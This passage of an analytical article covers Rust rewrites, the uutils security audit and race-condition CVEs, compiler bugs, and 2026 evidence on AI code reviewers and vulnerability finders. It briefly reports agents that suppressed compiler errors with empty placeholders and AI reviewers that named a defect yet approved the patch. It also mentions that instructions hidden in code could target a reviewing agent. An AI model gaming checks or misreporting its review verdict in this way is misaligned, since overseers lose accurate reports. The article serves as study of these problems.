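The uutils project is a better guide than Bun's rewrite to the flaws that remain when programmers follow Rust's rules, because Bun's agents produced thousands of unsafe blocks. Uutils is a Rust version of GNU coreutils, the basic commands for copying, deleting and listing files on most Linux systems. People began writing it in 2013, partly to learn Rust. Outside experts audited it in 2025 and 2026 and reported 113 issues. None of them were memory errors, but one let an attacker take over a machine.

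### The audit of Ubuntu's new commands

Canonical, the company behind the Linux system Ubuntu, made uutils the default in Ubuntu 25.10. Canonical wanted to keep uutils in version 26.04, which it would support for years, but its own review raised serious concerns, so it hired the security firm Zellic. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Zellic found 73 issues in the most security-sensitive commands, which it examined first, and 40 more in the rest. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the severity ratings of the first 73, which were 7 critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low.

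Canonical disclosed 44 CVEs. In corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, the Rust consultant Matthias Endler points out that competent people wrote the affected code and that neither the borrow checker nor Rust's usual checking tools caught any of the flaws.

### A file swapped between two steps

The largest group of flaws involved files that an attacker could swap while a command was running. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reproduces the official descriptions of the 44 flaws, at least 11 of which involve a gap between two steps that should have been a single step.

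The `install` command, which copies a program into place, had such a gap (CVE-2026-35355). In simplified form, it did this:

```rust
fs::remove_file(target)?;                // 1. delete the old file
let mut output = File::create(target)?;  // 2. create a new one with that name
io::copy(&mut source, &mut output)?;     // 3. fill it
```

Suppose an administrator uses `install` to replace a file in a folder where other users can also write. An attack goes like this:

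1. `install` deletes the old file, so its name is free.
2. The attacker's program, which has been watching the folder, creates a symbolic link with that name. A symbolic link is an entry that redirects to another file, in this case `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps its users' scrambled passwords.
3. `install` asks the operating system to create the new file. The system finds the link, follows it and empties `/etc/shadow`.
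4. `install` copies the new program into the password file.

The attacker could not change `/etc/shadow` directly, but `install` was running with the administrator's permissions. The attack requires an account on the machine and good timing, though the attacker can use a program to retry it whenever the command runs.

The fix is to create the file with the `create_new` option, which makes the operating system refuse if anything already has that name, even a link. The system checks the name and creates the file in a single step, so an attacker cannot act between the two.

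This flaw resembles a use-after-free. In both cases the program keeps an address or a name after something else has replaced what it referred to. The borrow checker prevents this in the program's own memory because it checks all the safe code that uses a value. It can't check another user's program, which can rename files on the disk without changing the text in `target`.

C doesn't prevent this mistake either, but corrode suggests that C programmers may find it easier to avoid. They commonly open a folder once and work through that open folder, which an attacker can't swap, whereas Rust's most convenient functions take a path and look it up again each time. Collin Funk, who helps maintain GNU coreutils, wrote on Hacker News that Rust's standard file functions made such races far too easy to write. A better library could help, as one did with login tokens in the benchmark by Santos de Moura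 and colleagues.

Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of these races. Holwerda (2026) relays in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* that the uutils developers had fixed the problems by September. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* that Ubuntu 26.10 then moved those three commands to Rust, completing the migration.

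### Lessons the old code had already learned

Many of the other flaws were places where the Rust version behaved differently from the GNU one.

| Command | What the Rust version did | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| `chroot` | Looked up a user's name after entering a folder the attacker might control | The attacker's code runs as administrator |
| `chmod -R` | Protected the top folder only if the user typed it as `/` | Typing `/../` changes permissions on the whole system |
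| `kill -1` | Read `-1` as "every process" instead of as a signal number | The command stops every process it can reach |
| `nohup` | Let other users read the file where it saves a program's output | Secrets leak |
| `sort --files0-from` | Stopped if a file name was not valid Unicode text | One odd file name halts an automated job |

The `chroot` flaw is the worst of them, according to corrode. The command confines a program to one folder, which the program then treats as the whole disk. The Rust version entered the folder and then looked up the user while it still had full permissions. That lookup loads extra code from the disk, which by then meant the confined folder, so an attacker who could write there could supply code that ran with full permissions. GNU's version looks up the user before entering the folder. Swapping two lines fixes the bug, but to spot it a reviewer has to know that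 looking up a user can run code.

A commenter on Hacker News argued that the developers knew Rust but lacked experience with Unix, the family of systems these commands come from, and that the GNU developers had dealt with most of these problems decades ago. A fresh design, unlike a close translation such as Bun's, risks reintroducing problems that the original developers had already solved. The uutils project now runs GNU's tests on its commands, which should catch the differences that those tests cover.

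The rewrite did achieve the memory safety that Rust is meant to provide. Corrode lists nine memory bugs that GNU coreutils fixed between 2021 and 2026, including buffer overflows in `pwd`, `unexpand` and `split`, and says the Rust version shipped none over a comparable period. Funk corrected this on Hacker News by linking to an old memory flaw in uutils. Other commenters replied that the developers had fixed it long before Ubuntu adopted the project, but the flaw dates from 2021, which is within the period corrode compared. One against nine is still a clear difference. But the 44 CVEs came from months of paid searching, so comparing them with GNU's nine memory bugs can't show which version is safer overall.

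Canonical said that the developers had resolved the vast majority of the issues from the audit, but Funk found three of the flaws in a fully updated copy of Ubuntu 26.04. One was in `tail`, which shows the end of a file and can keep printing new text as the file grows. If an attacker replaced the file with a link to a protected file, `tail` followed the link and printed the protected file. Funk acknowledges that, as a GNU developer, he may overestimate how much these bugs matter in practice.

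The audit also left out how Canonical builds and packages the commands. A reader replying to Ubuntu's statement counted 523 entries in the project's list of outside packages and asked whether anyone had checked them. Such a list can include packages that the finished program never uses, so the number overstates the exposure. An Ubuntu developer answered that Canonical was working on the security of Rust packages, but its new system for recording which packages a program contains did not yet work for these commands. Memory safety offers little protection against a malicious package, because ordinary safe functions can delete files or send them elsewhere.

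### Undefined behavior from safe code

The uutils developers made mistakes that Rust is not designed to prevent. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported memory errors, which Rust is meant to prevent, in the ready-made code that comes with the language. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several such errors, including cases where a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behavior. The lab searched for them with Hyenas, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

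Many safe functions in the standard library run unsafe code internally, and Bae traces the bugs to three kinds of misplaced trust.

**Trusting code not to panic.** When a Rust program meets an error it can't handle, it usually panics, which means it abandons what it was doing and cleans up. Sometimes it catches the panic and continues. If a panic interrupts unsafe code halfway, the code may leave data in a state that nobody planned for.

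An older bug, CVE-2021-28876, shows how this happens. It is not one of the lab's finds. The function `zip` goes through two lists together and pairs up their items. As cvelogic summarises it, a panic could make `zip` fetch the same item twice without the usual checks. Reduced to its core, the faulty order was:

```text
item = fetch(i)    // may run the user's own code, which may panic
i = i + 1          // never happens if it does
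```

If `fetch` panics and the program carries on, `i` still points to the item that `zip` has already requested. Fetching it again can give one value two owners and so lead to a double free. The compiler could not prevent this because the unsafe code fetched items in a way that relies on the programmer to keep count. Moving the second line above the first fixes the problem.

**Trusting users' implementations.** Library code often calls functions written by the programmer who uses it, such as one that compares two items. Safe Rust allows those functions to be wrong. For example, a function might report ten items and then supply twelve. If the library's unsafe code reserved room for ten and skipped the bounds check, it writes past the end. The library has then turned an ordinary mistake in safe code into a memory error.

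**Trusting the underlying system.** Unsafe code may also go wrong when the operating system doesn't behave as the code assumes, and the compiler cannot check that assumption. On Linux, for example, a special file, `/proc/self/mem`, represents a program's own memory. A Rust program can open this file and overwrite any part of its memory with ordinary file functions, without an unsafe block.

Panics and faulty user code were familiar dangers. Bae had earlier worked on Rudra, a tool that searched 43,000 Rust packages for three patterns, including errors after a panic. According to Georgia Tech, it found 264 previously unknown memory errors, two of them in the standard library. Years later, the same kinds of mistakes still appeared in code that nearly every Rust program depends on. This makes it harder to assume that ordinary projects get their unsafe code right, especially one with as many unsafe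 blocks as Bun. Bae considers errors at the boundary with the operating system a newer area, which searches can now cover.

### Why Rust counts more bugs as its own

Bae concludes that Rust's high standard is hard to meet but worth keeping. One reason is who has to fix a mistake. In C, if a programmer passes overlong text to `strcpy` and causes a buffer overflow, everyone blames the programmer. In Rust, if safe code can make a library function misuse memory, the library is at fault, even if no real program has ever used it that way. Once the maintainers fix that function, every program that updates is protected, which is especially useful when no one has read the program.

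This also means that CVE counts for Rust and C/C++ measure different things, as *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) warns. *What constitutes a vulnerability?* (without.boats) argues that C and C++ would have a "practically infinite" number of such CVEs by Rust's standard, and that calling Rust's cases vulnerabilities at all makes the language look worse than it is. The objection is reasonable for a function that could fail only in a contrived program, but users still need to hear about the flaw because they can't easily tell whether their own program would trigger it.

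FORGE's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, written mostly in C, had more immediate consequences. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes from the 59 reports. The lab also demonstrated eight attacks in which an ordinary user gained full control of the machine. The kernel is far larger than Rust's standard library, so comparing the two searches can't show how much safer Rust is.

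The compiler can also contain errors. A report on 13 October 2026 showed that the borrow checker accepts certain programs that read freed memory. As *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains, a structure declares that one of its fields will hold only long-lived data, but the compiler lets a program store a short-lived reference there. Clean-up code then relies on the declaration and uses the reference after the data has been freed. In December, Anthropic described a separate error that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), the company had asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, and the model instead produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads freed memory.

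These errors probably matter little for everyday code. The Rust project says that exploiting the October bug takes deliberately malicious code, so an agent is unlikely to write it by accident. An attacker who can add code to a program usually has simpler ways to do harm. The errors matter more for a service that runs strangers' code and relies on safe Rust to confine it. A reviewer who looks only for the word `unsafe` would miss such an attack.

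### What a change of language removes

Memory-safe languages deal thoroughly with a few types of flaw and hardly at all with others.

| Type of flaw | Effect of a memory-safe language | What else can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Prevents it in safe code | Bounds checks added to C or C++ |
| Use-after-free | Prevents it in safe code | Special hardware, in part |
| Crash on unexpected input | Little; a failed bounds check can itself cause a crash | Handling errors instead of stopping |
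| File swapped between two steps | None | Operations that check and act in one step |
| SQL injection | None | Keeping commands and users' text separate |
| Missing permission check | None | A clear rule about who may do what, and tests of that rule |

How much a company gains therefore depends on which flaws it has now. Take two products with 100 vulnerabilities a year each. The first is a system written in C, where 70 are memory errors, the share that Microsoft and Chromium reported. The second is a web application in Python, where 2 are memory errors, an assumed figure that allows for the C libraries underneath. Suppose both companies could move everything to safe Rust without making any new mistakes:

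```text
C system:          100 − 70 = 30 left
Web application:   100 −  2 = 98 left
```

The first company gains even more than the count suggests, because memory errors are often among the most dangerous flaws. The second company has paid for a rewrite and gained almost nothing.

If the amount of code triples and Xia and Miller's ratio of 1.14 applies to the remaining vulnerabilities, as in the earlier example of a company that adopts agents, each total grows by a factor of 3.42.

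| | C system | Web application |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities a year at the start | 100 | 100 |
| After a perfect move to safe Rust | 30 | 98 |
| After agents also triple the code | 103 | 335 |

The company with the C system now has about as many flaws as it started with, though they are less dangerous and it has three times as much software. The growth in code has cancelled the 70 percent reduction from moving to Rust. Without that move the company would have had 342 flaws, so the language still matters a great deal. But Rust can remove memory errors only once, while the number of other flaws keeps growing as agents add code.

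Tests of machine-written code suggest that the flaws Rust does not prevent are also the ones agents handle worst. Veracode used only memory-safe languages, so memory safety could not have prevented any of the failures it recorded. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, Rust would have prevented the flaws that agents avoided most often, but not server-side request forgery and information exposure, which agents almost always failed to avoid.

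### The compiler as a coach for agents

Rust's compiler may also help agents in a way that these sums leave out. Matsakis (2026) argues in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* that the compiler's strict rules keep agents on track. Niko Matsakis is one of Rust's main designers and admits that he would naturally think so, but the mechanism is plausible. If an agent writes code that uses a value after giving up ownership of it, the compiler reports the line and the broken rule, and the agent can correct it. In C, the same mistake might go unnoticed until a customer reports a crash. Python does not report even a misspelled field until the program reaches that line.

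Matsakis also thinks that tests alone are less convincing when an agent wrote the code. He describes agent-written programs that pass the first few tests and then fail the next one in a bizarre way, because the agent never understood the logic he wanted. A type system, the part of a language that records what kind of data each value may hold, applies to every line of the program, including lines that no test runs.

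Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the stronger claim in January 2026 that Rust is perfect for agents because "if it compiles it's ~correct". The uutils commands all compiled despite their flaws. Matsakis sees some truth in Brockman's remark but does not go as far. He notes that types can rule out certain bugs without showing that a program does what its user wanted.

The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the argument for it. Matsakis quotes the Rust developer David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. That shows how popular Rust has become with people who use agents, but not whether the code is better. Bun's rewrite supports the idea that compiler errors make good instructions for agents, although some agents suppressed the errors with empty placeholders. Nobody ran the same project in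 another language for comparison.

Veracode's results suggest that a strict language doesn't by itself lead a model to secure choices. Java's compiler checks far more than Python or JavaScript do before a program runs, yet models did worst in Java, and about twice as well in C#, which is similarly strict. The test gave the models no compiler feedback, so it can't show whether such feedback would help. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks in Rust and in a more permissive language, let them run the compiler, and count the remaining flaws of each type.

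Agents also weaken an old objection to Rust, that it takes too long to learn. Matsakis's talk *RIIIR* (2026) presents AI as a way around this problem, with the compiler as a safeguard against the agent's mistakes. That seems fair for safe code, but the compiler can't verify that an agent's unsafe block is sound, and neither can a developer who has never learned the ownership rules.

A team can make the compiler catch more than memory errors if it builds its own rules into the types. Take a function that deletes an account:

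```rust
fn delete_account(admin: &Admin, account: AccountId) { /* ... */ }
```

If `delete_account` requires an `Admin` value, and the only way to obtain one is to pass the permission check, the compiler rejects code that calls the function without the check. A missing check, which scanners rarely detect and agents often forget, becomes a compile error with a line number. But an agent that writes `delete_account` itself may leave out the `admin` parameter, and the program will still compile, so someone has to decide which functions need that parameter.

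## 2026: tests, AI reviewers and bug finders in place of human readers

Rust's compiler checks memory use in every line of safe code, whether or not anyone reads it. To catch other flaws, teams that don't read their code depend on tests, fuzzers, scanners and AI reviewers. AI reviewers improved quickly in 2026. In one large benchmark, the best found 72 percent of known bugs, while a model five months older found 48 percent. But every check misses some flaws, and several checks may miss the same ones. AI also became so good at finding vulnerabilities in existing software that confirming and fixing them became harder than finding them.

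### What passing tests can show

A test shows that a program gives the right answer for one input. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment, using AI agents in place of human programmers, to see whether programs written by different agents fail on the same inputs. The results also show how much a set of tests can miss. The task was to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers gave it to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 random tests. They then ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven made no mistakes, the other 21 failed on some inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469.

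Most of the bugs were rare enough to slip past 200 tests. In each of the three languages, there were 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed. A program that fails only on those inputs has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests:

```text
(1 − 419 / 1,000,000)^200 ≈ 0.92
```

A team would need about 7,150 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of exposing the bug.

The usual cause was a mistake in geometry. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, they also fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side, so the programs could wrongly answer no. A tester who knew this could have exposed the bug with one test. An agent that misunderstands the geometry would probably leave that case out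 of its tests too. Tests that check only ordinary use miss security flaws in the same way, as the benchmarks of agent-written code showed.

Mutation testing looks for gaps in the tests by planting errors in the program:

```text
original:  if age >= 18: allow()
mutant:    if age >  18: allow()
```

If the tests never try an age of exactly 18, both versions pass, and the team learns that a test is missing. The result is usually a score, the share of planted errors that made at least one test fail.

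A high mutation score means that the tests detect changes to the code, but the code can still be wrong. In the missile programs, a mutation tool would have altered the faulty circle formula, and tests with ordinary triangles would have failed, as they should. The tests could have earned a perfect score with the wrong formula still in the program.

### Fuzzers and scanners

Fuzzers mostly detect crashes, so they will not catch a missing permission check unless someone has stated the rule, for example that no customer may open another customer's order.

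*Following Dragons* (2026) tested a way to guide fuzzers with code review comments. The researchers collected 234 comments, 117 of them about security, and turned some into annotations that steer a fuzzer towards suspicious parts of a program. A person could match only 41 of the 117 security comments to a particular function. When a person and a language model annotated the same functions, the fuzzer found partly different crashes, so a team would benefit from using both. However, the method depends on reviewers' doubts about the code, so it can't help a project that nobody reviews.

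Static analysis produces more warnings than people want to check. In an industrial study, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a language model sorted the warnings and explained its verdicts, which cut the average time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. The model only judged warnings that the analyser had already raised, so it couldn't find bugs the analyser had missed. The study also dealt mainly with memory errors, which follow clearer patterns than permission flaws.

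### How many bugs AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can look for flaws that don't violate any fixed rule. The most thorough measurement of how well this works is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. An AI agent then reviewed that pull request with access to the whole project, without being told that it contained a bug. A review counted as a success if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

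The open-source part of the benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 projects. In about half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the project merged the change, while in the rest people found it only afterwards.

| Reviewing model | Found, of bugs people caught before merging | Found, of bugs people caught later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
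| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

The last column is more impressive because those bugs had already got past the project's own review. Claude Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of them, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used a similar method but got lower scores, with the best reviewers finding only about a third of the known defects. Older models and harder bugs probably explain most of the difference. All the defects came from problems that users reported after the change had been added to the project. GPT-5 mini found 33.7 percent of them, almost exactly its score on the later bugs in the table.

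They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. It found 8.1 percent of the known defects, although 78 percent of its comments were useful. A team that judges a reviewer by how sensible its comments seem could therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

Review agents usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. In Yang's analysis of six leading models, the agents opened the file that contained the bug in 96 percent of reviews and commented on that file in 80 percent, but identified the bug in only 56 percent. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only 8 percent of their steps. They also accepted what comments and descriptions said about the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition did not do what a comment and the pull request's description said it should, but every model approved the change.

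Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on 800 tasks from two large private code bases. A reviewer could see the bug in the changed lines alone in 46 percent of the open-source tasks but only 23 percent of the private ones. Finding the remaining bugs required knowledge of the wider system. The private projects are probably a better guide for most companies.

Human reviewers' catch rate is hard to compare with the agents', because the researchers fixed it at half by choosing equal numbers of bugs caught before and after merging. Comparing types of bug is more informative. People were better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and worse at spotting severe bugs.

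Older evidence suggests that human code review was never mainly a search for bugs. In a 2013 Microsoft study that Osmani (2026) cites in *The Code Nobody Reads*, only 14 percent of 570 review comments concerned defects. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT also made only 10 percent of the suggestions that human reviewers made, but about 40 percent of its additional suggestions were worthwhile.

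### False alarms

A reviewer's catch rate means little without its rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that rejected every change would catch every bug. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) measured both rates on programs whose correctness the researchers had audited. When the AI reviewers had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8 percent of the buggy programs and rejected 16 percent of the correct ones. The researchers had planted the bugs, which may be why the reviewers caught far more than in Yang's benchmark.

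How much a rejection means also depends on how common bugs are. The table applies the two rates to 100 programs.

| Buggy programs in 100 | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 15.7 | 11% |

As the code improves, a growing share of the alarms are false, and developers have more reason to ignore them. At Anthropic, by contrast, engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of the AI reviewer's findings as wrong, according to Osmani. The two figures measure different things. Anthropic counts individual comments, and its figure doesn't include bad comments that engineers ignore without marking them as wrong.

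AI reviewers sometimes identify a defect and still approve the patch. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting, and its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. The model may have treated the affected behaviour as outside the task's requirements. A team that reads only the verdict would miss the defects named in the reviews.

### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

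The obvious remedy for an imperfect reviewer is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same flaws. If their miss rates are p1 and p2, the share of flaws that both miss is:

```text
p1 p2 + r √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))
```

The first term is the share that both would miss if their misses were unrelated. The second term adds the extra share that both miss because their misses are correlated. The correlation r is 0 if the misses are unrelated and rises as they coincide more often.

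Suppose, for illustration, that one reviewer misses 30 percent of flaws and the other misses 40 percent. If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 12 percent of flaws get past both reviewers. If r is 0.5, the share is 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.224, or about 23 percent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 flaws, of which the better reviewer alone would miss 300.

| Correlation r (illustrative) | Flaws both reviewers miss | Extra flaws the weaker reviewer catches |
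|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 120 | 180 |
| 0.17 | 158 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 232 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 0 |

With these miss rates, r can't go above about 0.8, because the two reviewers can't both miss more flaws than the better one misses alone. At that limit, the weaker reviewer catches none of the flaws the better one misses.

Yang's results allow a rough estimate of the correlation between a person's misses and an agent's. People missed half of the bugs, Claude Opus 5 missed 28 percent, and 18 percent were missed by both. If their misses were independent, that overlap would have been 14 percent, so the correlation (r) is about 0.17. People and agents complement each other well on this benchmark. The real correlation is probably higher, because the benchmark can't include bugs nobody has found, and many of those are presumably hard for both.

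Two models may tend to fail on the same tasks. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than usual on the tasks that Claude Fable 5 had failed. The results imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the two models' mistakes in writing code, but the figure for reviewing code could differ.

The missile programs' failures overlapped even more. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were unrelated. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, and 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Programs often shared the misunderstanding even when they were written by different agents or in different languages.

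Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the same idea on 224 programming problems with twelve models. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs' failures had been unrelated. When the programs came from a single model, the share was below 30 percent.

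An AI reviewer's skill can matter more than who made it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models correct each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

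Claude's reviews greatly improved Codex's solutions, but Codex's reviews made Claude's worse, breaking 13 correct solutions and repairing three. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it repaired three and broke three. This is discouraging for projects such as Bun's rewrite, where Claude reviewed its own code, although Bun also had a compiler and a large test suite to catch bad corrections.

Yang and colleagues also found no advantage in pooling reviews from different models. Pooling three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its catch rate from 57 to 61 percent, while pooling reviews from three different models raised it to 60 percent. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to list more findings and rank them did slightly better than both and cost about as much as a single review.

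AI reviewers miss some bugs because the code doesn't contain the facts needed to spot them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a bug planted in software that handles medical codes. It broke an official rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis. Four models reviewed the code five times each, and none noticed. When the bug instead broke a rule about ships' identification numbers, Claude caught it every time and another model, Q, never did. A second model therefore helps if it happens to know the missing rule, but someone has to write the rule down if no model knows it.

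### Monperrus's case for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, one of the researchers behind the missile experiment, made the boldest case for AI review. In his June 2026 position paper, *The End of Code Review*, he argues that teams should stop requiring people to inspect most changes. The paper contains no new experiment.

He begins with the purposes of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. He argues that agents can serve each purpose at lower cost. They can read the whole project and its history, check every change with the same care and write explanations for whoever needs them.

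Monperrus then argues against requiring people to approve agent-written code. The code looks plausible, so a tired reviewer tends to approve it, and the approval makes it look safe. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and reviews become more superficial. Developers at large organisations already spent 10 to 15 percent of their time on reviews. He would let an independent agent approve routine changes and have people review high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to answer.

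The surveys of rushed reviewers support his description of the problem, and Yang's benchmark gives an estimate of how many more bugs his solution would miss. Claude Opus 5 alone caught 71.9 percent of the bugs, while Opus 5 and the human reviewers together caught 82.1 percent, so dropping the human reviewers would let through another 102 bugs in every 1,000. But those reviewers had mostly read changes of a size that a person could write, and reviewers overwhelmed by agents' work might add less.

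Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. To reduce missed defects, he suggests using several independent agents that must all agree. His experiment, published the same month, shows that this independence is hard to achieve but useful even when imperfect.

Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, objects to the argument that a person is unnecessary because a machine can perform each separate function of their work. He calls this the "substitution myth". In his view, it leaves out what a reviewer does by combining those functions. If an experienced engineer says "I don't understand this", the confusion is a finding, because the next person to maintain the code will be confused too. A reviewer may also ask whether the change should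 exist at all.

His best point is that human reviewers may know things that aren't in the project's files. A reviewer may remember that a service failed last Tuesday, or that the company's lawyers have forbidden the team to log a certain field. Even a more capable model can't use a fact it never received. The company could write such facts down, but only the ones somebody thinks of. The weaker results on private code are consistent with this. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) also supports it. The paper studied reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. The best AI reviewer raised under 4 percent of the concerns that people had raised, and one AI reviewer praised a file for a folder reference that a person had flagged as wrong.

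Allspaw is less convincing when he says that engineers easily notice what is missing. He gives no measurements, and reviewers in real projects overlook missing checks too.

### Osmani's case for risk and ownership

Addy Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, takes a position between the two. He used to advise developers to review every line of generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, he writes that every change still needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it, but that reading the code carefully is only one way to review it.

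In Osmani's earlier essay, the depth of review depends on how much harm a failure could do, how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. His later essay adds how hard a failure would be to undo. Automated checks may be enough for a colour change on an internal dashboard, because a mistake takes a minute to correct. But somebody should read a change that deletes old customer records, even if all the tests pass, because the deletion may be impossible to reverse.

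At Anthropic, an AI reviewer checks nearly every pull request, but a person approves what merges and decides how closely to look. According to Osmani, the company estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. That is a large benefit for a check that takes little effort, but about two-thirds of the bugs would still have reached users unless something else stopped them.

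Teams can stop following this proposal without deciding to. Osmani himself cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, showing that as teams used more AI, they merged 31.3 percent more pull requests with no review. Those changes went unreviewed because reviewers had fallen behind, not because anyone had classified them as safe, and teams with disciplined practices fared no better. Naming an owner doesn't solve this either. The typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. With that increase, an owner who spends the same time on review has about an eighth as long for each line, and may be accountable for code they understand no better than anyone else does.

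Teams could make the proposal more reliable by having the merge system refuse any change to payments or permissions until a named engineer approves it, even when the queue is long. Yang and colleagues offer evidence for other rules. Agents missed more bugs in large pull requests and in those that mixed several kinds of change, and a system can detect both traits before anyone reads the code. The odds of catching a bug were also about half as high when the pull request was a bug fix, which a busy team might approve as routine.

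### 37,966 findings and 217 recorded fixes

Models can use the same abilities to review new changes and to search old code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its Mythos model for this second purpose. By early June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

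Anthropic also searches open-source projects for bugs itself and publishes a ledger of the results, which the security company VulnCheck has followed closely. The September figures below come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

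| Anthropic's open-source findings | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in about two months and recorded only 15 more fixes. In November, 3.0 percent of the publicly listed findings were marked as fixed, down from 7.4 percent in September. The share was only 0.6 percent of all the November findings, but that total includes flaws that maintainers hadn't heard about and so couldn't repair.

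The count of fixes is also incomplete. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair flaws in their own products without any entry in the ledger. Anthropic didn't update the ledger between May and early September, so repairs may take a while to appear. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has its own interest in the comparison. These points don't explain why recorded fixes barely increased while the public list grew by more than 4,600.

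Findings also have to be confirmed. Anthropic puts its rate of true findings at 94.2 percent, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Both figures could be accurate, since a report can describe a real bug that is of no use to an attacker. Someone who knows how people use the program has to judge whether a bug is dangerous, and a convincing report about a harmless bug can take as long to assess as one about a dangerous flaw.

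This has given Linux maintainers more work. In a discussion of LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), a member of the kernel's security list wrote that the list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by March 2026, and that most were correct. If we assume, only to give a sense of scale, that each report took two hours to assess, the work would have grown from about five hours a week to between 70 and 140. The team brought in more maintainers.

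After a patch is written, somebody must check that it closes the flaw and breaks nothing else. The kernel developer observed that fixes prepared in secret generally need a second fix for problems the first one causes. The project then has to publish a release, and users have to install it. AI can help with several of these steps, but a mistaken repair to a widely used library can break thousands of programs, so maintainers have good reason to be slow. Some organisations are funding this work. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reported in October that Red Hat had dealt with 400 flaws through a programme for its customers.

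### What cheap discovery does for attackers

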